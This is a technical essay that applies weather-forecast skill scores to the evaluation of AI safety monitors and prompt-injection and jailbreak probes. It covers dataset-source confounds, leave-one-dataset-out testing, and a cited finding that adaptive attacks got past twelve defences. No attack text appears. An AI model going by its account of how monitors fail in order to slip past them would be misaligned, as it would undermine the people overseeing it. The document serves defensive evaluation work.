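Pooling can also give some groups too much weight. In a second experiment, Hamill and Juras used forecasts that were worthless on one island and good on the other. They measured skill with the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts after discounting the hits expected by chance. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.19, near the midpoint between the islands' own scores of 0 and 0.42. They then made the event much more common on the island with good forecasts, and that island's own score rose to 0.53. The pooled score rose to 0.50 because more than 98% of the hits now came from that island.

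The effect also appears in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day. The threat score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six categories by how often such rain falls and averaged the category scores.

Another remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. The European weather centre ECMWF does something similar in its precipitation score, which sets the boundary between "light" and "heavy" rain based on each weather station's climate (ECMWF, *Forecast evaluation*).

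### All-harmful and all-harmless datasets

Safety benchmarks often resemble the most extreme version of the two islands, where the event always happens on one and never on the other. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduced a common design by combining one harmless dataset with one malicious one, training a probe on 80% of the prompts and testing it on the rest. Accuracy exceeded 98% for every combination of datasets. A rule that used only the source of each prompt would have scored 100%, so no classifier could have shown any skill over it.

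The probes failed on unfamiliar datasets, catching between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset, depending on the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bread" for "How to make a bomb". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased two of the rewritten datasets to change the form as well, the probes flagged at most 17%. They had evidently learned to recognize the phrasing of requests in the malicious datasets. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

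Larger collections don't necessarily avoid the problem. *SoK* (2025) introduces JailbreakDB, which combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. It does record each prompt's source, so users can check how well the source alone predicts whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

### Leaving one dataset out

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin measured the problem on a benchmark of 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He merged two similar datasets for testing, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

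Fomin trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, he divided all the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth and repeated this until he had tested on every part. Prompts from every dataset therefore appeared in both training and testing. In **leave-one-dataset-out** testing, he trained on 16 datasets, tested on the one left out and repeated this for each dataset.

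The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training. This means the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious–harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Across four models from three families, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Results for single datasets varied far more. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of them without training on that dataset, and a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

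Some developers already test on data that differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes only on such data, and set the thresholds using yet another distribution.

### What the source alone predicts

Fomin's comparison lacks a baseline that uses only a prompt's source dataset and predicts that dataset's share of malicious prompts as the probability that the prompt is malicious. The paper lists the dataset sizes and malicious shares needed to calculate this baseline's score.

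The rule's AUC is the average share of harmless prompts that a malicious prompt outranks, with ties counting as half. For example, the Qualifire dataset is 40% malicious, so the rule gives each of its prompts a score of 0.40. A malicious Qualifire prompt therefore outranks all 47,005 harmless prompts from datasets with a lower malicious share and ties with Qualifire's own 3,000. That makes 47,005 + 1,500 = 48,505 of the 55,950 harmless prompts, or 86.7%. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each dataset.

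| Dataset | Malicious share | Malicious prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmless prompts outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six all-malicious datasets | 100% | 23,120 | 0 | 100% |
| BIPIA | 95.3% | 14,295 | 705 | 99.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.5% | 2,000 | 210 | 98.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 49.7% | 4,970 | 5,030 | 93.9% |
| Qualifire | 40.0% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 86.7% |
| Deepset | 37.2% | 203 | 343 | 83.7% |
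| SafeGuard | 30.3% | 2,496 | 5,740 | 78.3% |
| Five all-harmless datasets | 0% | 0 | 40,922 | – |
| **All** | **46.7%** | **49,084** | **55,950** | **97.4%** |

The average over all malicious prompts is 97.4%, so the rule has an AUC of about 0.974 without using the text of any prompt. It would catch 47% of the malicious prompts with no false alarms by flagging only the six all-malicious datasets.

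The probe's 0.996 is 0.496 higher than random scores would get, and the source rule achieves 0.474 of that improvement, or 96%. The probe's skill relative to the source rule is (0.996 − 0.974) / (1 − 0.974), or about 0.85. This is still a large improvement, and the probe could only have made it by learning something about the prompts in the mixed datasets. But an evaluator who saw only the 0.996 would not know that the source rule alone reaches 0.974.

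The source rule requires the source of each prompt as an input, but a classifier can infer it. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset from the model's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

The appropriate baseline for the probe's 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing is 0.5, not the source rule's 0.974. That test excludes the dataset from the probe's training data, so the source rule would have to work without the dataset's malicious share.

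Hamill and Juras advise checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before scoring anything else. Fomin's benchmark would fail this check. The source rule, which predicts each dataset's own malicious share, has a Brier score of 0.061, compared with 0.249 for predicting the overall malicious share, so its skill score is 0.75. Its skill is zero if the baseline is each dataset's own share.

### Scores within the mixed datasets

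The six mixed datasets show what the probe adds beyond knowing an example's source. For each dataset, the next table compares the accuracy of a probe trained without that dataset to the accuracy of the better constant rule.

| Dataset | Better constant rule | Probe | Skill of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.3% | 63.1% | −6.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.5% | 78.6% | −1.3 |
| Jayavibhav | 50.3% | 69.1% | 0.38 |
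| Qualifire | 60.0% | 77.8% | 0.45 |
| Deepset | 62.8% | 77.7% | 0.40 |
| SafeGuard | 69.7% | 96.7% | 0.89 |

This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the constant rule is chosen using whether most of the dataset is malicious, information the probe lacks. The probe also used a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset, although the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The AUC within each dataset doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of malicious prompts. It ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, where instructions are hidden in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The probe therefore ranked prompts better than chance on all six datasets, but its usefulness on a new dataset was hard to predict.

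Differences between the datasets in the share of malicious prompts can explain only part of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912. On Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, the probe classified 94.5% of held-out prompts correctly when it had trained on other prompts from that dataset, and 69.1% when it had not. The probe must also have learned to recognise attacks by features specific to that dataset.

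### The same baseline for X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a source baseline for neural networks trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the researchers added a trivial model that ranked images by hospital alone and had an AUC of 0.861.

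The neural network scored 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A separate network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They built training sets with an equal number of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from these hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from these hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The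 Indiana scores are imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network had learned to recognise the hospital.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make probes rely less on the source, and none closed much of the gap. Training the classifier against a second model trained to identify the dataset improved leave-one-dataset-out performance by 0.4 percentage points, but the results were unstable. Giving more weight to small datasets or rare attack types made performance slightly worse. The largest gain was 0.7 points, on a Gemma model, from deleting 22 features whose usefulness depended on the dataset.

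The most informative attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered the result by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too. Fomin does not claim to have shown that source features cause the gap. When he deleted the 14 source features he had found on Llama, the average AUC within the mixed datasets fell by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information.

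In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. The average AUC for Llama rose from 0.898 to 0.936 across nine datasets, each left out of training in turn. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked almost as well by this measure. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate rose from 31% to 51% with the real labels and fell to 22% with the meaningless ones. The AUC gain was only 0.6 points on a Qwen model that already scored well, and David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap.

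### Limits of separate scoring

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how well a classifier performs on a different fixed set of prompts, but not how well it performs against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Fomin makes this point and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and others, in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

The test is also easier when the dataset left out resembles one still in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of plainly harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when he left out the whole category. He also found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, so the same prompt can appear in both the training data and the test.

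A more basic objection is that a difference between groups can be real information. In slides on their work, Hamill and Juras consider the argument that a pooled score is correct and merely uses a different definition of climatology. They reply that people will draw the wrong conclusions from such a score, and that the varying climate should be treated as a predictor.

How to treat a difference in harmful share between sources depends on whether it exists in a safety classifier's live traffic. Suppose that commands hidden in web pages are attacks far more often than commands typed by users. A monitor should use that fact, but the operator already knows where each text came from, so the fair baseline is the harmful share of each channel in live traffic. The shares in a benchmark usually reflect only what its compilers collected. In Fomin's benchmark, all the emails from the Enron collection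 are harmless and all those from a prompt-injection contest are malicious, and no operator should expect that pattern in live traffic.

Separate scoring also needs enough cases of both kinds in each group. In Fomin's benchmark, 61% of the prompts belong to datasets that are all malicious or all harmless, where AUC is undefined. David and Fomin therefore compared each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts. That makes the datasets easier to compare, but most of the malicious and harmless prompts still come from different sources.

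Datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts can have too few for precise measurements. The official test portion of Deepset has 116 prompts, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 2.5-point gap that Fomin found there could easily be due to chance. WildJailbreak has only 210 harmless prompts, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Small groups also make the baseline look too good if evaluators calculate its base rate from the cases they are scoring. With ten cases in a group, a forecaster who states the true long-run frequency will have a skill score of about −0.11, because the baseline is fitted to those ten outcomes. Evaluators can avoid this by estimating the base rate from separate data. They can also merge groups with similar base rates, as Hamill and Juras did when they sorted the rainfall locations into six categories.

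## Skill scores for yes-or-no alarms

The scores that Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle proposed for Finley's table all give zero to a forecaster who issues warnings at random. But the scores they give Finley differ widely, and the scores they give a monitor for rare harms differ even more.

### Three replies to Finley

**Gilbert** gave no credit for correct "no tornado" forecasts, which were easy to get right. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 random warnings would have produced 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits on average. Finley had 28. Gilbert subtracted the 1.8 chance hits and divided by the number of occasions with a tornado warning, a tornado or both (123), reduced by the same 1.8:

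(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

**Peirce** imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts and a guesser makes the rest. If the guesser warns of a tornado with probability *g*, the detection rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*g* and the false alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*g*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *i*, so Peirce's score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate:

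0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's table is what we would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and someone else had made the rest, warning of a tornado at random 5.5% of the time.

**Doolittle** applied Gilbert's correction to all correct forecasts, including those of "no tornado". With 100 random warnings, a forecaster would have made 147.4 errors on average, and Finley made 95:

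1 − 95/147.4 = 0.355

Doolittle published this formula in 1888 but, according to Murphy, did not claim that it had any scientific value. Heidke proposed it again in 1926, and meteorologists named it after him. Doolittle favoured a different measure, the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which gives Finley's forecasts a score of 0.142. Machine-learning researchers use the square root of that measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient.

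Researchers in several fields later reinvented these scores, so the same number can appear under different names.

| Score | Formula | Finley | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits) | 0.216 | Equitable threat score |
| Peirce | detection rate − false alarm rate | 0.523 | True skill statistic, Youden's J, informedness |
| Heidke | 1 − errors / (average errors with as many random flags) | 0.355 | Cohen's kappa |

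### Why one monitor gets such different scores

In the earlier example of one million interactions, the monitor caught 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raised 9,990 false alarms.

| Score | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of accuracy | −9 | Does the monitor make fewer errors than never flagging? |
| Peirce | 0.98 | How much more often does it flag a harmful case than a harmless one? |
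| Heidke | 0.16 | Does it make fewer errors than the same number of random flags? |
| Gilbert | 0.09 | Of all cases that were flagged or harmful, what share are hits, after removing chance hits? |

The last three scores start from the same quantity. The monitor raised 10,980 flags, which would have produced 11 hits if placed at random, so it has 979 hits more than chance. The scores differ in what they divide this number by:

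- **Gilbert** adds all 10,000 errors, for 979 / (979 + 10,000) = 0.09.
- **Heidke** adds half the errors, for 979 / (979 + 5,000) = 0.16.
- **Peirce** divides by the extra hits of a perfect monitor. It would flag exactly 1,000 interactions, and 1,000 random flags would produce one hit, so the score is 979/999 = 0.98.

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, derive Heidke's and Peirce's scores from the general skill formula and find that they differ only in the denominator. Both denominators compare a perfect forecaster with a guesser, but the guesser in Heidke's issues as many warnings as the real forecaster did, while the one in Peirce's issues only as many as there are events. A monitor that flags far too often therefore gets a large denominator under Heidke's score but not under Peirce's.

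Peirce's reasoning shows how a score of 0.98 can go with nearly 10,000 false alarms. The monitor's results match what we would get if a perfect monitor classified 98% of the interactions and coin tosses decided the remaining 20,000. The coin tosses would flag about 10,000 of those, nearly all of them harmless.

Reporting both Gilbert's and Heidke's scores adds no information over reporting one, because Heidke's equals 2*G*/(1 + *G*), where *G* is Gilbert's. Monitors therefore always rank in the same order on both.

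### What happens as harm becomes rarer

The next table keeps the monitor's detection rate at 99% and its false alarm rate at 1%, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Peirce | Heidke | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Heidke's and Gilbert's scores shrink towards zero as harmful requests become rarer, even if the monitor has not changed. A fall in either score from one month to the next may mean only that users sent fewer harmful requests. Peirce's score avoids this problem, but false alarms barely affect it when events are rare. It then tends towards the detection rate, as CAWCR notes. Stephenson calls this a weakness, since the Peirce score for Finley's forecasts depends almost entirely on his 28 hits and 23 misses.

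The size of the effect follows from the formula. With 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless interactions, one more hit raises Peirce's score by 1/1,000, and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/999,000. A single hit therefore makes up for 999 false alarms. Consider two monitors on the same million interactions:

| | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 5% |
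| Hits | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 999 | 49,950 |
| Peirce | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Heidke | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Gilbert | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The lenient monitor does better on Peirce's score. It catches 90 more harmful interactions than the strict monitor but raises 48,951 more false alarms, or about 544 for each extra hit. The strict monitor does much better on the other two scores.

Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only published skill score suited to rare and severe events such as avalanches, where missing an event is usually far worse than a false warning. They also distinguish between testing whether events were forecast, as Peirce's score does, and testing whether forecasts came true. Their argument for Peirce's score is a good one for avalanche warnings but weaker for a monitor that sends every flag to a human reviewer, because reviewers who face 50 false alarms for each real one may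 stop reading carefully. Neither kind of score can be right for every operator, since each fixes the relative weight of misses and false alarms regardless of how much harm they do.

### The odds ratio

Another measure that doesn't depend on the base rate is the odds ratio, which medical researchers use widely:

odds ratio = (hits × correct rejections) / (misses × false alarms)

The odds ratio divides the odds that a harmful case is flagged by the odds that a harmless case is flagged. Random flagging gives 1. Finley's forecasts give 45, and the monitor in the one-million example gives 9,801.

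Finley's odds ratio of 45 means that the odds of a warning were 45 times as high before a tornado as on other occasions. CAWCR's teaching page wrongly describes it as the odds that a tornado warning would be a hit rather than a false alarm, which were 28 to 72.

Stephenson recommends the odds ratio partly because its significance is easy to test. The natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(1/hits + 1/misses + 1/false alarms + 1/correct rejections). For Finley's forecasts, this gives a 95% range of roughly 25 to 82, far above 1. The approximation becomes unreliable when any count is below about five, which is common in tests of good classifiers. TWGuard, for example, raised only one false alarm on its test set, and its odds ratio would have been infinite if it had raised none.

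### Equitability and hedging

A score is *equitable* if all random forecasters, including those who always give the same forecast, get the same score on average. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) explains that under any other score, a guesser can outrank a forecaster with real skill.

F1 can rank a monitor that separates harmful from harmless cases below a baseline that flags everything. Suppose that on a balanced test, a monitor catches 50% of harmful cases and flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 for flagging everything. Peirce's score is 0.45 for the monitor and 0 for flagging everything.

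The meteorologists Gandin and Murphy, who defined equitability in 1992, also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four counts, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Only Peirce's score, or a rescaled version of it, meets both conditions. Hogan and colleagues see little reason to require a weighted sum and would drop that condition. They also show that Gilbert's score, known as the "equitable threat score", is not strictly equitable, because random forecasts score slightly above zero on average. The excess falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases, so it hardly matters in practice.

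Equitability is related to *hedging*, which means issuing a forecast that differs from one's real judgement to get a better score. Stephenson tested several scores on his coin-toss version of Finley's table. This version discards about half of the warnings and has 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct rejections. The changed forecasts contain less information, so a good score should fall.

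| Measure | Finley's forecasts | After random discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Skill of accuracy against "never a tornado" | −0.86 | −0.45 |
| Gilbert | 0.216 | 0.150 |
| Heidke | 0.355 | 0.261 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0.261 |
| Odds ratio | 45 | 28 |

Here, discarding warnings at random raises accuracy and the skill score based on it but lowers the other four scores. Peirce's score falls by about half because the detection rate and the false alarm rate fall in the same proportion. It now equals Heidke's, as it always does when there are exactly as many warnings as events.

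A score that penalises random changes to a monitor's flags can still encourage deliberate ones. To maximise accuracy, a developer should flag a message only if it is more than 50% likely to be harmful. To maximise the Peirce score, the developer should flag every message whose probability of harm exceeds the base rate, here 0.1%. Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), point out that every score for yes-or-no forecasts favours some such cut-off. If an operator asks for one cut-off but judges the monitor by a score that favours another, the developer has a reason to hedge by departing from the cut-off the operator asked for.

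### Extremal dependence indices

Harm can become rarer in a test because harmful requests make up less of the traffic, which leaves the detection rate and false alarm rate unchanged. Evaluators can also make harm rarer by defining it more narrowly, for instance by counting only detailed attack plans instead of every request about weapons, which usually changes the detection rate too.

Ferro and Stephenson illustrate this with six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland, checked against 6,266 measurements. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the detection rate fell towards zero and the odds ratio rose towards infinity. Such limits say nothing about whether the forecasts of extreme rain were any good. Their extremal dependence index (EDI) measures how quickly performance declines as events become rarer. With *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false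 alarm rate,

EDI = (ln *f* − ln *d*) / (ln *f* + ln *d*)

The EDI is 0 for random flags, for which *d* = *f*, and its maximum is 1. At Eskdalemuir it settled near two-thirds for the heaviest rain. The formula implies that at an EDI of two-thirds, the detection rate is the fifth root of the false alarm rate, so a forecaster detects 40% of events at a false alarm rate of 1%, 25% at 0.1% and 16% at 0.01%.

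The EDI could help compare monitors for harms of different rarity. Suppose one monitor catches 60% of a harm with a base rate of 1%, another catches 40% of a harm with a base rate of 0.01%, and each raises as many flags as there are harmful cases. Their Peirce scores are 0.60 and 0.40, but both have an EDI of 0.83. By this measure, the second monitor is as skilful as the first and catches a smaller share because its task is harder.

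A symmetric version, SEDI, gives the same result if evaluators swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless":

SEDI = (ln *f* − ln *d* − ln(1 − *f*) + ln(1 − *d*)) / (ln *f* + ln *d* + ln(1 − *f*) + ln(1 − *d*))

Ferro and Stephenson insist that, before computing either index, evaluators adjust the threshold until the number of flags equals the number of events. Without this step, the monitor in the one-million example has an EDI of 0.996 despite its 9,990 false alarms. If raising the threshold cut its flags to 1,000, of which 600 were hits, the EDI would be 0.88. The need for this adjustment seriously limits both indices, because it requires the monitor's underlying scores and so is impossible for a product that returns only a verdict.

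Zero counts also cause problems. A monitor that misses nothing has an EDI of 1 no matter how many harmless cases it flags, as long as it leaves some unflagged, and SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. Small samples can also distort scores of this kind. Hogan and colleagues examined an older score related to the EDI on 1,000 cases with a base rate of 2%. Random forecasts averaged about −0.5 instead of 0, and getting within 0.01 of zero took more than 25,000 cases. With 20 events and 20 random warnings in 1,000 cases, guessing produces an average of 0.4 hits and usually none, which gives the minimum score of −1.

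### When nobody can count the correct rejections

We can count Finley's correct rejections because he issued a forecast for every district at fixed times. Modern forecasters issue a tornado warning when a storm looks dangerous, so there is no natural count of the times they correctly issued none. The same problem arises in monitoring AI agents, which may work for hours on an open-ended task.

Suppose a monitor of coding agents raises 50 alarms, of which 30 are correct, and misses 10 incidents. The evaluator could count the agents' 100,000 actions as the cases, or their 200 work sessions, assuming no session has more than one alarm or incident.

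| Measure | 200 sessions | 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 99.97% |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 14,991 |
| Peirce | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Heidke | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gilbert | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Critical success index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Skill of accuracy against never flagging | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The **critical success index** leaves out correct rejections:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

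Gilbert proposed the critical success index in 1884, before he added his correction for chance. Meteorologists later reinvented it twice, in 1949 as the "threat score" and in 1975 under its present name. As the number of correct rejections grows, the number of hits expected by chance approaches zero. Gilbert's chance-corrected score then approaches the critical success index, Heidke's score approaches F1, and Peirce's score approaches the detection rate.

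Gilbert himself thought the uncorrected index was far from a fair measure, because it depends on how common the event is. Finley's forecasts score 0.228 on it for tornadoes and 0.966 for no tornadoes. Ebert and Milne note that the same value of the index, or of F1, can be better than chance in one sample and worse than chance in another. An evaluator needs the number of correct rejections to tell which.

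One remedy is to fix the unit in advance, such as one verdict per session, and then use the ordinary scores. The unit should match how harm occurs. In 1887 the meteorologist G. E. Curtis objected that Finley's fixed districts were unrelated to where tornadoes were likely on a given day, and suggested forecasting for a movable rectangle of about 400 by 600 miles. Dividing an agent's work into sessions can be just as artificial if an attack spans several sessions.

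An evaluator can also replace chance with a real baseline. Never flagging makes one error for each incident, so comparing the monitor with it doesn't require a count of correct rejections, as the last row of the table shows. Nor does a comparison with any simple rule run on the same activity. If a keyword list catches 20 of the 40 incidents and raises 60 false alarms, its critical success index is 20/100 = 0.20. The monitor's skill over the list is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.38. Both figures still require a count of the misses, and in live agent activity an incident that neither the monitor nor the list flags may never be discovered.

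## Scoring probabilities when harmful cases are rare

Gilbert's, Peirce's and Heidke's scores evaluate flags, so their results depend on the threshold for flagging a case. Many safety classifiers also give each case a probability of harm, which evaluators can score directly, usually with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. On average, both scores are best when the stated probabilities match the true ones, but when harm is rare they can give very different assessments of the same classifier.

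### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability of harm and *x* is the outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

A scoring rule is **proper** if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. Her expected Brier score is

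*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term on the right depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) gives one example, the average absolute difference between *p* and *x*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 9% expects a penalty of 0.164 if she states 9%, but only 0.09 if she states 0%. Under this score, she should state 0% whenever she believes the probability is below 50%, which is almost always the case when the harm is rare.

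The logarithmic score is −ln *p* for a harmful case and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, averaged over all cases. Machine-learning researchers call it log loss or negative log-likelihood. The expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = *q*, so this score is strictly proper too. The Brier penalty for one case is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty for stating 0% for a case that turns out to be harmful is infinite.

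### The score to beat

For climatology, both *p* and *q* in the formula above equal the base rate *b*, so its expected Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.000999.

A monitor with a Brier score of 0.0015 looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, especially since stating 50% for every case would score 0.25. But its skill against climatology is

1 − 0.0015/0.000999 = −0.50

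Its errors are 50% larger than those of a rule that never reads a message.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show whether a poor score comes from badly chosen probabilities or from a failure to tell cases apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the parts from three sets of forecasts: the stated probabilities, climatology and a recalibrated version. To recalibrate, the evaluator replaces each stated probability with the share of cases given that probability that turned out to be harmful. Then:

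- **Reliability** = Brier score of the stated probabilities − Brier score of the recalibrated ones
- **Resolution** = Brier score of climatology − Brier score of the recalibrated probabilities
- **Uncertainty** = Brier score of climatology

The Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. Skill against climatology is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

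The same subtractions work with other scores and baselines. Siegert applied them to forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score for full probability distributions. Replacing climatology with a persistence forecast as the baseline reduced the resolution from 0.079°C to 0.043°C, because persistence already captured part of the warming trend. An evaluator of safety classifiers could similarly use a calibrated keyword list as the baseline.

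Recalibration can overfit. If every case has a different stated probability, each group contains only one case, and its observed frequency is just that case's outcome. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping similar probabilities or fitting a smooth curve, preferably on separate data.

### One million interactions, scored as probabilities

The monitor in the one-million example flagged 10,980 interactions, 990 of them harmful, and missed 10 harmful ones. The table shows scores for the same flags with three sets of probabilities. The 99% and 1% are the frequencies a developer would have observed on the balanced test.

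| Probabilities | If flagged | If not flagged | Brier score | Brier skill | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags read as certainties | 100% | 0% | 0.010000 | −9.0 | infinite | −∞ |
| Frequencies in the balanced test | 99% | 1% | 0.009900 | −8.9 | 0.0560 | −6.1 |
| Frequencies in live traffic | 9.0% | 0.001% | 0.000911 | 0.09 | 0.0035 | 0.56 |
| Climatology | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0 |

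Reading the flags as certainties gives a reliability of 0.009089, a resolution of 0.000088 and an uncertainty of 0.000999. Nearly all of the Brier score therefore comes from calling 9,990 harmless interactions certainly harmful. Assigning a probability of 9.0% to flagged interactions and 0.001% to unflagged ones reduces reliability to zero and raises the skill from −9.0 to 0.09.

Recalibration left the resolution at 0.000088 because the monitor still flags the same interactions. It assigns the same probability, 9.0%, to the 990 hits and the 9,990 false alarms. Changing the two probabilities it outputs cannot separate these groups, so the operator would need a better monitor or the finer scores from which this one produced its flags.

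The Brier skill of recalibrated yes-or-no flags equals the squared correlation between flags and outcomes, the measure Doolittle favoured for Finley's table. If Finley had stated a 28% chance of a tornado in place of each warning and a 0.9% chance otherwise, his Brier skill would have risen from −0.90 to 0.14. For rare events, the squared correlation is roughly the detection rate times the precision, which is 0.99 × 0.09 for the monitor here. A monitor whose flags are mostly wrong therefore cannot have a high Brier skill, however well its developer calibrates it.

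### Why two proper scores disagree

For each of the 990 harmful interactions that the monitor caught, climatology gives a 0.1% chance of harm and the recalibrated monitor gives 9.0%. The higher probability reduces the Brier penalty by 17%, from 0.998 to 0.828, and the logarithmic penalty by 65%, from 6.9 to 2.4. The logarithmic penalty falls more because its change depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 90, while the change in the Brier penalty depends on their difference, which is only nine percentage points.

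The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in the same way on calibration errors. Predicting 0.1% when the true frequency is 9.1% adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score, the same as predicting 50% when the true frequency is 59%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 20 times as much as the second.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argues for the logarithmic score by showing that it is the only score that adds up over forecasts, is strictly proper and depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. He also describes the Brier score as an approximation to it for single events, but the figures above show that the approximation is poor when stated probabilities are wrong by a large factor. His uniqueness argument is weaker for yes-or-no events, because the Brier score also meets all three conditions there.

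A single harmful case given a probability of 0% makes the average logarithmic score infinite. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a minimum probability in advance. If the recalibrated monitor assigned unflagged interactions a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.001%, its logarithmic skill would fall only from 0.56 to 0.55.

CAWCR raises a different concern about squared errors. Forecasters at an airport may have good reason to predict fog too often, because unexpected fog is costly, and the Brier score penalises them harshly for it. But they can report honest probabilities and still issue a warning when the probability of fog is only 5%. Overstating the probability would mislead users whose costs differ. Each proper score is in effect an average over many possible ratios of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, and the logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier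 score to very high ratios.

### Objections to skill scores for probabilities

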